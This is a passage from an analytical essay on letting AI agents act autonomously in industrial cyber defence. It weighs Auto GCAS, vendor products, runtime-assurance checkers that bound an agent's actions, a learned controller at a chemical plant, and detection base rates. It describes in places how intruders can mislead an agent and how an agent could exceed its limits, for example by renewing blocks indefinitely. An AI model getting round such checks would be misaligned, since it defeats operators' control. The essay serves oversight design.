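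In May 2016 a student pilot over the American Southwest lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from more than 15,000 feet to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first two mean that the system must never endanger the aircraft or pilot by its own action, and that it must leave pilots free to fly low and in close formation. Testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by the end of testing in 2010.

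The official tally has grown slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved after it entered service in 2014, with the most recent save in July 2020. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that by late 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people. Lockheed Martin reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved.

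The counts differ partly because people disagree about what a save is. The Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, whereas Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the jet himself. Even on the strictest count, the software has saved more than ten people by acting without permission. Pilots who once disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft now ask when they will get it, an Air Force safety engineer told Cremedas. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

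### How far the analogy reaches

These machines show that a person need not approve every action on which lives depend, and few people disagree. The agencies behind the 2025 guidance for industrial plants themselves rely on safety instrumented systems. Their doubts are about AI, so supporters have to show that an AI agent has the features that make a relay or Auto GCAS trustworthy. Four features seem to matter: a narrow function, fixed logic, few inputs and a known safe state.

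An engineer can permit an agent to block one named connection and nothing else, which gives it no more choice of action than a relay. Many research agents have far more choice. The language-model defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, can add firewall rules, kill processes, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys.

Fixed logic is harder to achieve. Engineers can freeze a trained model so that the same input gives the same output, but they still can't read its rule as they can read a relay's settings. The language model in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* introduces "probabilistic variation" into the choice of response. A product that keeps learning from the network will treat the same traffic differently over time.

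An agent could also work from few inputs, but it would be much less useful. A relay can detect a fault from little more than voltage and current. No similar pair of readings is enough to detect an intruder, so the agent has to weigh many kinds of evidence, some of which may come from the intruder. The terrain that Auto GCAS avoids stays the same, but an intruder can mislead an agent by copying a contractor's habits or planting a false maintenance ticket. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when conditions shift or an adversary manipulates the system.

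The most obvious thing an agent lacks is a known safe state that applies everywhere. A jet about to hit the ground should almost always climb. A relay can disconnect a faulty line and leave engineers to deal with the effect on customers. An agent in a plant has no such default, because even stopping a pump is safe in some processes and dangerous in others. Engineers could define a safe response for one pump in one process, but they would have to do so again for the next.

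The analogy also fails because the two systems act at different points. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, when a conscious pilot who knew where he was would already have pulled up, so it rarely overrules a good decision. Vendors promote autonomous response for acting at the first suspicious connection, which is when the evidence is weakest.

Supporters can fairly reply that fixed protection works only where engineers can state the danger as a number, so it can't catch an intruder who sends valid commands from a stolen laptop. A plant that wants fast protection against such an intruder has to accept a system that uses judgment. This is a good reason to want an agent, but it undercuts the comparison with relays, because the plant needs the agent where a fixed rule won't work, which is where the comparison is weakest.

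### A commercial product for industrial networks

Companies already sell systems that make such judgments. In *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks* (Cox-Robinson, 2024), a Darktrace product director describes the company's industrial product. The software continually learns from the plant's own traffic which devices normally communicate and how. When new traffic departs from that pattern, the software assesses how abnormal it is and whether it indicates a threat. It then cuts only the anomalous or risky connections, so that the equipment can keep running.

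In the pump case, the product would have learned that the supervisory system contacts the controller constantly and the engineering laptop rarely does. It could block traffic from the laptop to the controller without interrupting the operator's connection. This is close to the selectivity NERC describes, and it is the design's most attractive feature. But because the product measures only how unusual traffic is, it could also block a rare maintenance job.

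The plant's owner decides whether the product acts alone or in human confirmation mode, in which it proposes an action and waits for approval. This setting can differ for each device, type of device or part of the network. Darktrace also lists stronger actions, from blocking all of a device's incoming or outgoing traffic to quarantining it entirely. An owner can limit the autonomous mode to certain hours or events, for example by allowing it at night on office computers and never on the controllers. Darktrace says that many customers start in confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks, but it doesn't say how many of them run industrial plants.

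Darktrace's evidence that its product works comes largely from its own case studies. *Stopped in its tracks* describes a ransomware attack on shared files in which the product acted one second after detection and blocked anomalous connections for five minutes. The attacker encrypted only four files. Darktrace offers no independent check of these figures, and the case concerns office files, where wrongly blocking a connection does much less harm than it would at a cooling pump. Another vendor, Nozomi, has moved its industrial software from passive detection to automatic blocking, according to a SecurityBrief UK report based on the company's own account. Independent trials of such products in working plants are hard to find, so a buyer has to rely mostly on the seller's claims or run a trial in confirmation mode.

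Darktrace is more cautious about general-purpose AI. When it opened its products to outside AI assistants, it advised customers in a later blog post to keep human oversight of any action that could cause disruption.

### Advocates with nothing to sell

Some of the strongest support for full autonomy comes from defence ministries. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a collaboration that British, American and Canadian defence bodies formalised in 2024, building on earlier military research into autonomous cyber defence. The researchers want fully autonomous defence that responds faster with less human intervention, and they have military platforms in mind. A ship or aircraft under attack presumably can't count on having a network specialist aboard, so the first two steps of the argument apply especially strongly to it.

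Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) went beyond simulation and tested their agents on a virtual network of working computers, with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out of the machines while disrupting the users as little as possible. Overall, the trained agents defended the network more efficiently than hand-written rules did, and they came closest to the performance of human operators.

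That result is stronger evidence than a vendor's case study, because the researchers penalized the agents for the disruption they caused. It is still weak evidence about agents in a chemical plant, because nothing in the test could overheat, and a lost connection reduced availability for users but injured nobody. The test is also not typical of the field. According to *COHORT* (2026), defensive agents mostly operate in abstract simulators or run playbooks, which are response sequences written in advance by people.

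Researchers who expect autonomous defence to spread also attach conditions to it. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, observe that security centres are beginning to hand over containment to agents, and they borrow an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under specified conditions. They would let an agent act only when its actions are bounded, people can interrupt and recover from them, and investigators can reconstruct them from evidence. A ten-minute block on one laptop might well meet these conditions, but stopping the cooling pump probably would not, since nobody can restore the lost cooling.

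## The case for autonomy within fixed limits

Supporters of bounded autonomy would give an agent permission for specific actions in specific contexts, rather than decide how far to trust it as a whole. The agent in the chemical works might be free to block the engineering laptop for ten minutes between batches, but need approval to do so while the laptop is loading a new program into the pump's controller. It might never get permission to stop the pump while the reaction gives off heat, however well it has done everything else.

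Supporters of autonomy within fixed limits agree with one rival position that some responses can't wait for a human, and with the other that an open-ended agent's behaviour is hard to predict. They want people to decide in advance, action by action, what the agent may do alone, and to build equipment that keeps it within those limits. Because an engineer chose each of those actions, someone can answer for them.

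### Which actions to permit

Whether an agent should be allowed to act on its own depends mostly on four things: how bad the result is if it acts and is wrong, whether staff can undo the action and its physical effects, how many machines and people the action reaches, and how long the plant can wait for a person before the delay does harm. Sharma and Pursiainen use a similar list for infrastructure and add legal requirements, the complexity of the task and the mental load on operators.

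A short deadline makes waiting more dangerous, but it doesn't make the action any safer. If urgency were enough on its own, any emergency would justify any action. The time test should therefore count in favour of acting alone only when the action already rates well on the other three tests: severity, reversibility and reach.

This table applies the tests to the pump case, using the four levels of autonomy from the ladder in the first section. It is an illustration, and engineers at a real plant would have to fill in their own table.

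| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Time to ask a person | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket and save the suspicious traffic | A few wasted minutes | Yes | One record | Plenty | Act and report |
| Make the laptop's user log in again | A short interruption | Yes, within a minute | One session | Minutes | Act and report |
| Block the laptop from the pump controller for ten minutes | A contractor's job fails partway | The block in seconds, the job more slowly | One connection | Perhaps none | Act and report, but ask first if the laptop is loading a program |
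| Disable the laptop user's account across the site | Work stops on several machines | Yes, within minutes | Every machine the account can use | Minutes | Act unless vetoed within two minutes |
| Restore the controller's earlier settings | Cooling doesn't suit the current batch | The settings, but not the lost cooling | One vessel | Minutes | Act after approval |
| Stop the cooling pump | The vessel overheats | No | The vessel and anyone near it | Perhaps none | Advise only |

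Restoring the earlier settings can be dangerous, even though it only reverses what the intruder did. If the operators have since started a different batch, the old flow rate could be too low for it, and the agent would then cause the harm the intruder intended. In the table, restoring the settings therefore needs approval and the ten-minute block does not, although both actions affect a single controller.

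Stopping the pump has about the shortest deadline in the table, and the agent has the least permission to do it. That entry holds only for this process, so engineers can't copy the table from one pump to the next, and a site with hundreds of controllers will need a lot of engineering time to write one. Writing it also takes a network specialist to identify what a block would cut off and a process engineer to work out what would then happen to the vessel.

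How sure the agent must be before it uses a permission is a separate question, and the answer depends on how serious a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack.

### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen divide oversight more coarsely, into four modes assigned by function instead of by single action. Among these, full automation, in which nobody takes part in routine decisions, suits jobs such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from spreading. Human-on-the-loop oversight suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, where a person must be able to take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly. Human-in-the-loop oversight suits restoring or reconfiguring a service, because an error there could cause major physical, social or environmental harm.

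The paper calls the remaining mode "human in command". People set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the AI must refer a decision to a person, and the AI works only within these constraints. The paper recommends this mode for large infrastructure failures and cyber warfare, when somebody has to make political and ethical trade-offs.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend different modes for different sectors. For robots that inspect power lines and pipelines, they recommend a person on or in the loop, with people in command during a large outage. In hospitals, their default is a human in the loop. They allow spacecraft to run automatically in routine operation because signals take too long to arrive for a person to steer them. These recommendations are reasoned judgements based on law, technical standards and research on crises, and Sharma and Pursiainen don't test them.

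The mode that puts people in command seems too narrow. Somebody has to decide what the agent may do before it acts, so people need to be in command all the time, and a crisis is a poor moment to start writing limits. The modes also conflict when an action is both urgent and dangerous. A spreading blackout needs a response in milliseconds, but a wrong response could make it worse. Sharma and Pursiainen would automate the response if the design and its safeguards assure functional safety, so safety would depend mostly on the engineering.

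### Using a simple system to control a complex one

A permission table doesn't by itself stop an agent from taking a forbidden action. Even if the table is written into the agent's instructions, the agent may misread them or an intruder may give it new ones. Control engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they couldn't trust software upgrades.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run a factory process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to adopt it because the technician who wrote the controller programs had left, and the last attempt to change the code had brought the whole process down. Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for such situations. It lets new and possibly faulty software run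 a process while trusted software stands by.

The conditions a plant can be in can be divided into three groups. In operational states the plant runs correctly, in mishap states there is damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between them. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap. If the process leaves the operational states, a safety device takes over. All of the new software's outside communication also goes through a safety unit, which can therefore hold the software in a safe condition.

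To show that the design worked, Sha and colleagues built a computer that balanced an upright pendulum and invited audiences to put bugs into its control software. They say that the audience could improve the control but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, also applied the design to a process from semiconductor manufacturing.

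#### Judging a command without knowing whether it is right

The principle behind Simplex is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Sha illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct, but a fast one is too complicated to prove. A small checker can start a timer, let the fast program rearrange the list but not add or delete anything, and confirm that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the user gets a correct list either way.

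Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. But engineers may be able to tell whether it would keep the machine within its stability margin. Simplex rejects any command that might take the machine outside that margin and allows the rest, even though they may not be correct. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the simpler one could also handle.

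Engineers now call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter passes on safe commands unaltered and replaces or adjusts unsafe ones, staying as close to the original command as safety allows. It doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can even be a person, such as the pilot in the F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions. This independence suits AI agents well because engineers don't have to verify the filter again when a supplier replaces the agent's language model.

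#### Within the limits and still in danger

A system can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but will. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, the states from which the available controls can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For a car at distance *d* from the wall with speed *v* and maximum braking deceleration *a*, the safe set is the states where *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

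The cooling vessel needs the same kind of calculation. Suppose its temperature must stay below 95°C. Full cooling takes 40 seconds to have any effect, and in that time the temperature can rise by at most 0.2°C a second. The vessel could therefore heat up by another 8°C after the checker restores the flow, so the checker has to act by 87°C. If an agent asks to slow the pump at 90°C, the checker refuses, even though the vessel is still below 95°C.

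The fallback also has to work, and for a complicated process that may be difficult to prove in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

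Runtime assurance has a more basic limitation when the agent's job is security. The checker can't distinguish an intruder from a contractor any better than the agent can. It can only ensure that the agent's block leaves the operator connected and the vessel cool, which makes a wrong decision less harmful but no less likely. And rejecting a command keeps the plant safe only if the plant is safe without it. If an intruder is slowing the pump, rejecting the agent's response lets him continue.

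### What happens when the agent asks to block the laptop

At 2:10 a.m. the agent decides to block the laptop. In a bounded design it has no password for the firewall that controls the plant's connections, so it sends a request to a checker, a small program on a separate machine. The checker compares the action, target, duration and context, for instance whether the laptop is loading a program, with the permission table. It doesn't read the agent's explanation, because an intruder would try to plant a persuasive one. If anything falls outside the table, the checker rejects the request and alerts the operator.

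Sha sets three conditions for an arrangement like this. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the checker or the fallback, the fallback must run in time, and it must work despite the faults the engineers assumed could occur. An agent with administrator rights on the checker's machine would break the first condition, regardless of what is in the table.

Before it applies the block, the checker saves the firewall's current rules and confirms that it has a working command to restore them. If it can't, it refuses to apply the block. This ensures that a missing backup is discovered before the change is made. Even a good rollback plan restores only the settings and can't make up for lost cooling.

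The block then starts with a ten-minute timer. The timer runs in the firewall, so the connection comes back even if the agent has crashed. To extend the block, the agent has to show new evidence or the operator has to agree. Engineers should also cap the number of renewals, since an agent could otherwise make the block effectively permanent by renewing it every ten minutes. Expiry suits this action because the connection is normally open. It would work badly for other actions, such as restoring the pump's earlier settings, because the intruder's settings would come back when that change expired.

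The checker also limits how many connections can be blocked at a time. The limit might be two across the whole site, however many agents request blocks, so a confused agent could cut two connections at a time but not forty. This limit alone doesn't protect the operator, whose view of the process may depend on just one connection, so the table also needs a short list of connections that no agent may ever block.

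If all of this fails, the safety instrumented system still has to work. The agent should have no account on it or connection to it, and the checker should read the temperature from its own sensor. Otherwise, a single false reading could cause errors in the agent, the checker and the shutdown system at once. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian nuclear regulation requires complete separation between a plant's safety systems and its control systems. The paper recommends avoiding complexity wherever possible rather than trying to master it.

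A plant owner can test the finished design by reading the permission table and considering what an intruder who took over the agent could do. The intruder could take any action the table allows, as often as the count allows. If the owner finds that alarming, the table permits too much.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and places to attack, and they advise against it where a simple controller would do. The same advice applies to the pump. If a fixed rule that blocks any unscheduled laptop at night stops most of what the owner fears, he may not need an agent.

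### A chemical plant under learned control

In January 2022 an AI system took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, and ran them for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the operators wanted to heat it with as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow kept upsetting the balance, and conventional automatic control couldn't correct for this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

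The control-systems company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the system using reinforcement learning and gave it control in stages. It first learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team then compared its choices with past operating records, including its responses to problems. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were sound. For a time, the operators entered its recommended valve settings by hand (Yokogawa, *"A world's first" is now routine*). The team connected it to the valves only after that.

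The plant kept its conventional protections, including interlocks, which prevent an operation unless certain conditions hold. The control system worked alongside the emergency shutdown equipment. The team also planned for AI malfunctions, and staff could switch the AI off and go back to normal control if something went wrong.

Over the 840 hours of the test, the product met its standards and people mostly monitored the AI. Several times, though, operators called a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system, which is still in routine use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the year.

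All these figures come from the companies, whose accounts aren't fully consistent. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model could stay in use after the maintenance shutdown, but according to the later account, a new version started up in April 2022. The announcement also compares the AI with manual control, so it can't show how an improved conventional controller would have performed.

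Still, a learned controller ran dangerous equipment for over a year without anyone approving each move, and it fits the middle position closely. It had two valves to adjust, a level to hold and a fallback that the operators already knew. The case is weaker evidence for an agent that defends against intruders. Nobody was trying to deceive the distillation column's controller, and it could use the liquid level to check fairly quickly whether its last move was a good one. The pump agent may never get confirmation that the laptop it blocked belonged to an intruder. The trial also provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch a bad command, because the companies report no problem that called for them.

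### Earning more autonomy

The Yokkaichi team moved from simulation to advice to control as the system proved reliable. Many AI developers, researchers and government bodies now recommend a similar approach for AI agents in general, and the cybersecurity agencies advise phased deployment. People can't approve every step in a long chain of actions, so they should decide at defined points and pay closer attention to actions that are risky, irreversible or sensitive. They should loosen the approval requirements only as the agent builds a good record.

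The idea is older than AI agents. Sha and colleagues expected a new software component to start out under detailed monitoring and built-in safety checks. Engineers could reduce some of these safeguards as the risk fell, which was useful because the checks could slow the system down.

For the pump agent, it seems wise to relax approvals as its record improves but keep the limits fixed. If operators have agreed with its last 300 requests to block a laptop, there is a fair case for letting it make the next block alone. That record doesn't justify removing the checker, which is there for the rare event that those requests didn't include. The record also provides very little evidence about whether the agent should restore a controller's settings, so each type of action needs its own record. A new language model inside the agent ought to start a new record too.

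### Limits that are wrong

The most serious objection to bounded autonomy is that people set limits for the situations they know. The checker on the cooling vessel steps in at 87°C because engineers believed that the temperature could rise by at most 0.2°C a second. If deposits have built up in the cooling jacket and the true rate is 0.4°C a second, the vessel will heat up by 16°C before the cooling takes hold, and reach 103°C even though every part of the system worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model behind it.

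Engineers can respond by adding a margin for error, which leads to more refusals, or by watching for signs that the model no longer fits. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates uncertainty, so the system can switch controllers based on that estimate as well as when it nears a fixed boundary. In the pump case, a checker could compare the vessel's actual heating with the predicted rate and withdraw the agent's permissions when the two diverge.

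That helps with a jacket that slowly clogs, but less with what Sharma and Pursiainen call systemic surprise, a crisis nobody modelled in which a small failure spreads from one network to another. A permission table has a sensible default for this, which is that an agent has no permission in a context nobody listed. But a person or a monitoring system has to detect that the context is new, and an unfamiliar emergency can look like a familiar one for its first few minutes. Withdrawing the agent's autonomy also returns the work to people who are stressed and short of information. Sharma and Pursiainen concede that neither AI nor human judgement is enough by itself in such a crisis.

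A related objection is that individually safe steps can add up to an unsafe state. Suppose the operator can see the vessel's temperature through a main connection and a backup. The agent blocks one because of odd traffic, then blocks the other four minutes later for the same reason. The table allows both actions. Each block is brief, reversible and narrow, but together they prevent the operator from seeing the temperature while the reaction gives off heat.

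Simplex avoids part of this problem by judging the state a command would produce, not just the command itself. Researchers have tried to extend this approach to larger systems and longer plans. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract stating what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. If every contract holds, so do the limits on the whole system. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check whether the next manoeuvre is safe. Its framework also checks whether the vehicle could still finish its trip after a command, reaching its checkpoints while keeping out of restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget.

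A plant would need a checker that models the network and the chemistry together, including which connection carries which reading for which vessel. The more the checker models, the harder it is to verify, and the case for trusting it rested on its simplicity. A simpler rule may work better, in which the checker allows one action per vessel and refuses the next until the first has expired or the operator has reviewed it. This would have kept the operator's second connection open, but it would also limit the agent's response to an intruder who attacks two controllers on the same vessel at once.

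## How accurate detection must be before acting alone is worth it

A permission table lists what the agent at the chemical works may do alone, but not how sure it must be first. If the agent blocks the engineering laptop whenever it sees anything odd, it will cut off many contractors, but if it waits for certainty, it will rarely act in time. The calculation for choosing a level of certainty between these extremes is short, though some of the numbers it needs are hard to get.

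### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's alarm is real. Let *C* be the loss from acting when nothing is wrong. Let *D* be the loss the plant avoids by having the agent act now instead of waiting for a person to look. *D* is usually smaller than the full damage of an attack. If an intruder needs an hour to ruin a batch and the operator would stop him within ten minutes, the agent saves very little by acting alone, however valuable the batch is.

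If the agent acts, the plant loses *C* whenever the alarm is false, which averages (1 − *p*)*C* per alarm. If the agent waits, the plant loses *D* whenever the alarm is real, which averages *pD*. Acting alone pays when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or, rearranged:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If responding needlessly and waiting through a real attack are equally harmful, the agent should act only when it is more than 50% sure the attack is real. If waiting does 99 times as much harm, it should act when it is more than 1% sure.

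*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses the same comparison to work out when a system administrator should respond to an alarm. Like the formula above, its main analysis assumes that a correct response costs nothing. But a shutdown costs money even when the attack is real, and counting that cost for both real attacks and false alarms raises the threshold to *C*/*D*. The difference is negligible when *C* is a small fraction of *D*. It matters when the response costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents, but such a response is seldom worth automating.

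### How often an alarm is real

It is tempting to read *p* off the detector's specification. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, an alarm from it sounds 99% certain. But *p* also depends on the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs among all the events that the detector judges. Bayes' theorem combines the two. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that set off an alarm) and *b* for the base rate:

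*p* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The top line is the share of events that produce a real alarm, and the bottom line is the share that produce any alarm.

In a hypothetical plant, the agent judges 1,000 events a day, such as logins and commands to controllers. One event in 100,000 is malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over 100 days, it therefore raises about 100 false alarms and one real one, so *p*, the chance that an alarm is real, is about 1%.

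Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all twenty of those records and 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do.

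Axelsson worried that a person would learn to ignore the alarm. An agent can keep acting on alarms that a person would have stopped reading, but whether it should depends on how much harm or disruption the action would cause.

### One detector, two actions

Suppose that in the invented plant, responding quickly to a real attack would prevent a loss of $10 million. Shutting down the process costs $200,000 if the alarm is false, so acting on an alarm is worth it only if *p* is at least 200,000 / 10,200,000, or about 2%. With this detector, *p* is 1%. Over 100 days, an agent that shut down at every alarm would lose about $20 million to false alarms and save about $10 million.

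A brief block on one connection costs $5,000 if it is wrong, mostly in a contractor's lost time. Its threshold is about 0.05%, which the same alarm passes almost twenty times over. The agent would waste about $500,000 over the same 100 days. These figures assume that the block stops the attack as well as a shutdown would. If it worked only one time in ten, *D* would fall to $1 million and the threshold would rise to 0.5%, which the alarm would still pass.

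Equivalently, acting alone is worth it if there are fewer than *D*/*C* false alarms for each real alarm. This detector produces about 101, so acting alone is worth it for the block, where the limit is 2,000, but not for the shutdown, where the limit is 50.

Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would bring *p* to 1.94%, just below the shutdown's threshold of 1.96%. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change *p*. A buyer who wants an agent to take expensive actions should therefore ask about false positives first, although suppliers have an incentive to advertise the attacks they catch.

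Earthquake warnings are a real case of the same split. Minson, Baltay and colleagues point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) that nobody has time to approve these alerts before they go out. They imagined an ideal system that knows an earthquake's size and location the moment it starts but still can't predict exactly how hard the ground will shake at a given spot. They considered a user who suffers damage above a certain level of shaking.

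| The user acts when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

For someone who can drop under a desk in a few seconds, the bottom row is the best of the three. If damage costs a hundred times as much as the precaution, Minson and colleagues found that acting at a 5% chance prevents 80% of the losses, even though 79% of the alerts are false. The forecast is equally good for a nuclear power station, but an emergency shutdown there costs more than $250 million, so they doubt that these warnings are a good tool for triggering one.

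Engineers can also adjust the sensitivity of most detectors, and Ulvila and Gaffney showed how to choose the setting from the costs and the base rate. They used a 1998 test for the US military that had 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions in a day, and assumed that a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. At its best setting, one detector caught only 72% of intrusions, with 15 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions. If there were fewer than about one intrusion in 15 million sessions, the administrator would do best to ignore the detector. A plant could choose a setting for each action, with a sensitive one for the ten-minute block and a strict one for anything that affects the process.

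The agent can also look for more evidence before it takes a costly step. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and its waiting-time policies are meant to fall between the two. Suppose the agent checks the plant's work schedule after an alarm, and finds no job listed in 90% of real attacks but only 10% of false alarms. A missing job would then raise *p* from 1% to about 8%, which is enough to justify the shutdown. But the check helps this much only if it is independent of the alarm. If most false alarms come from contractors who forgot to log their work, the schedule will be empty in those cases too, and a missing job will barely change *p*.

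### What industrial detectors achieve

Much of the public evidence comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down water plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments. *SoK* (2023), a review of 609 papers that proposed industrial intrusion detectors, found that SWaT and one miniature gas pipeline supplied data for a fifth of those papers. The researchers ran the water plant normally for seven days and launched 36 different attacks, such as shutting down a pump, over another four.

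Detectors can appear very accurate on these data. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), a preprint about a small neural network for water treatment, reports that the network caught 99.2% of anomalous sequences of readings (13,387 of 13,495) and raised false alarms on 2.1% of normal ones (342 of 16,496). This means 97.5% of its alarms were real, a rate that would justify almost any response.

But about 45% of the test sequences were anomalous, and no working plant is under attack almost half the time. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the invented plant would have about 2,090 false alarms for each real one, and *p* would fall from 97.5% to 0.048%, slightly too low to justify even the $5,000 block. *Ti-iLSTM* puts avoiding missed anomalies ahead of avoiding false alarms. That makes sense, up to a point, for a tool that only alerts people, but the priorities should be nearly reversed for an agent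 that acts on each alarm.

The problem remains when single readings are counted instead of sequences. *SRLR* (2025) reports that attacks make up about 12% of the readings in SWaT's test data, which is still thousands of times the base rate in the invented plant.

#### How scoring flatters a detector

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance in an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks detected). Precision is the *p* in the decision rule, but measured at the frequency of attacks in the test data. A good F1 score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence of a high *p* at a plant where attacks are rare.

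For years, many papers also used a scoring method called point adjustment. A detector that flags any moment of an attack gets credit for detecting the whole attack, on the reasoning that one alarm is enough to alert someone. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the F1 score of the same alarms from 0.32 to 0.85.

This scoring method rewards guessing, because an attack that lasts for hours gives a detector thousands of chances to be right once. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) tested a detector that assigned a random number to each moment. The random detector scored 0.96 on WADI, a water distribution testbed, by flagging 0.17% of the moments. On both WADI and SWaT, it beat every real detector in the study.

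*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper from a leading machine learning conference, compared complicated neural networks with very simple methods, such as measuring how far a reading lies from the nearest normal one. The simple methods performed as well or better. Linear models also did about as well as several of the trained networks they replaced. A plant may therefore lose little by choosing a detector whose rule an engineer can read, and the agent's decisions would be easier to check.

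Even without point adjustment, a researcher can pick the alarm threshold that gives the best score after seeing which readings were attacks, whereas a plant has to set its threshold beforehand. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which scores detection on SWaT and WADI moment by moment, labels a threshold chosen this way as retrospective.

Newer scores are harder to game, some more than others. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) found that a random detector given only one try seldom came close to the best real detector on any of the newer scores. When the random detector could try repeatedly and keep its best result, one popular score became easy to game after three tries, and a family of others after about ten. Scores based on precision, which are also the closest to what the decision rule needs, barely changed, because a random detector's precision can't rise far above the share of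 readings that are real attacks.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is scored on individual readings or whole attacks. *INVARLLM* (2024) describes a detector that uses a language model to help find physical rules a plant should always obey. On individual readings, it had a false-positive rate of 4.1% and an F1 score of only 0.29. On whole attacks, it had no false alarms, because every burst of alarms overlapped a real attack, but it missed 7 of SWaT's 36 attacks.

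Both scores are valid. If an agent acts once per burst, the count of attacks is the relevant score. But the bursts lasted 21 minutes on average, and the second method does not penalize alarms that continue after an attack has ended. An agent that renewed its block at each new alarm would keep cutting off legitimate traffic after the attack was over. The plant has to measure *f* and *b* in the same unit, which should be whatever triggers the agent's action.

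#### From the laboratory to the plant

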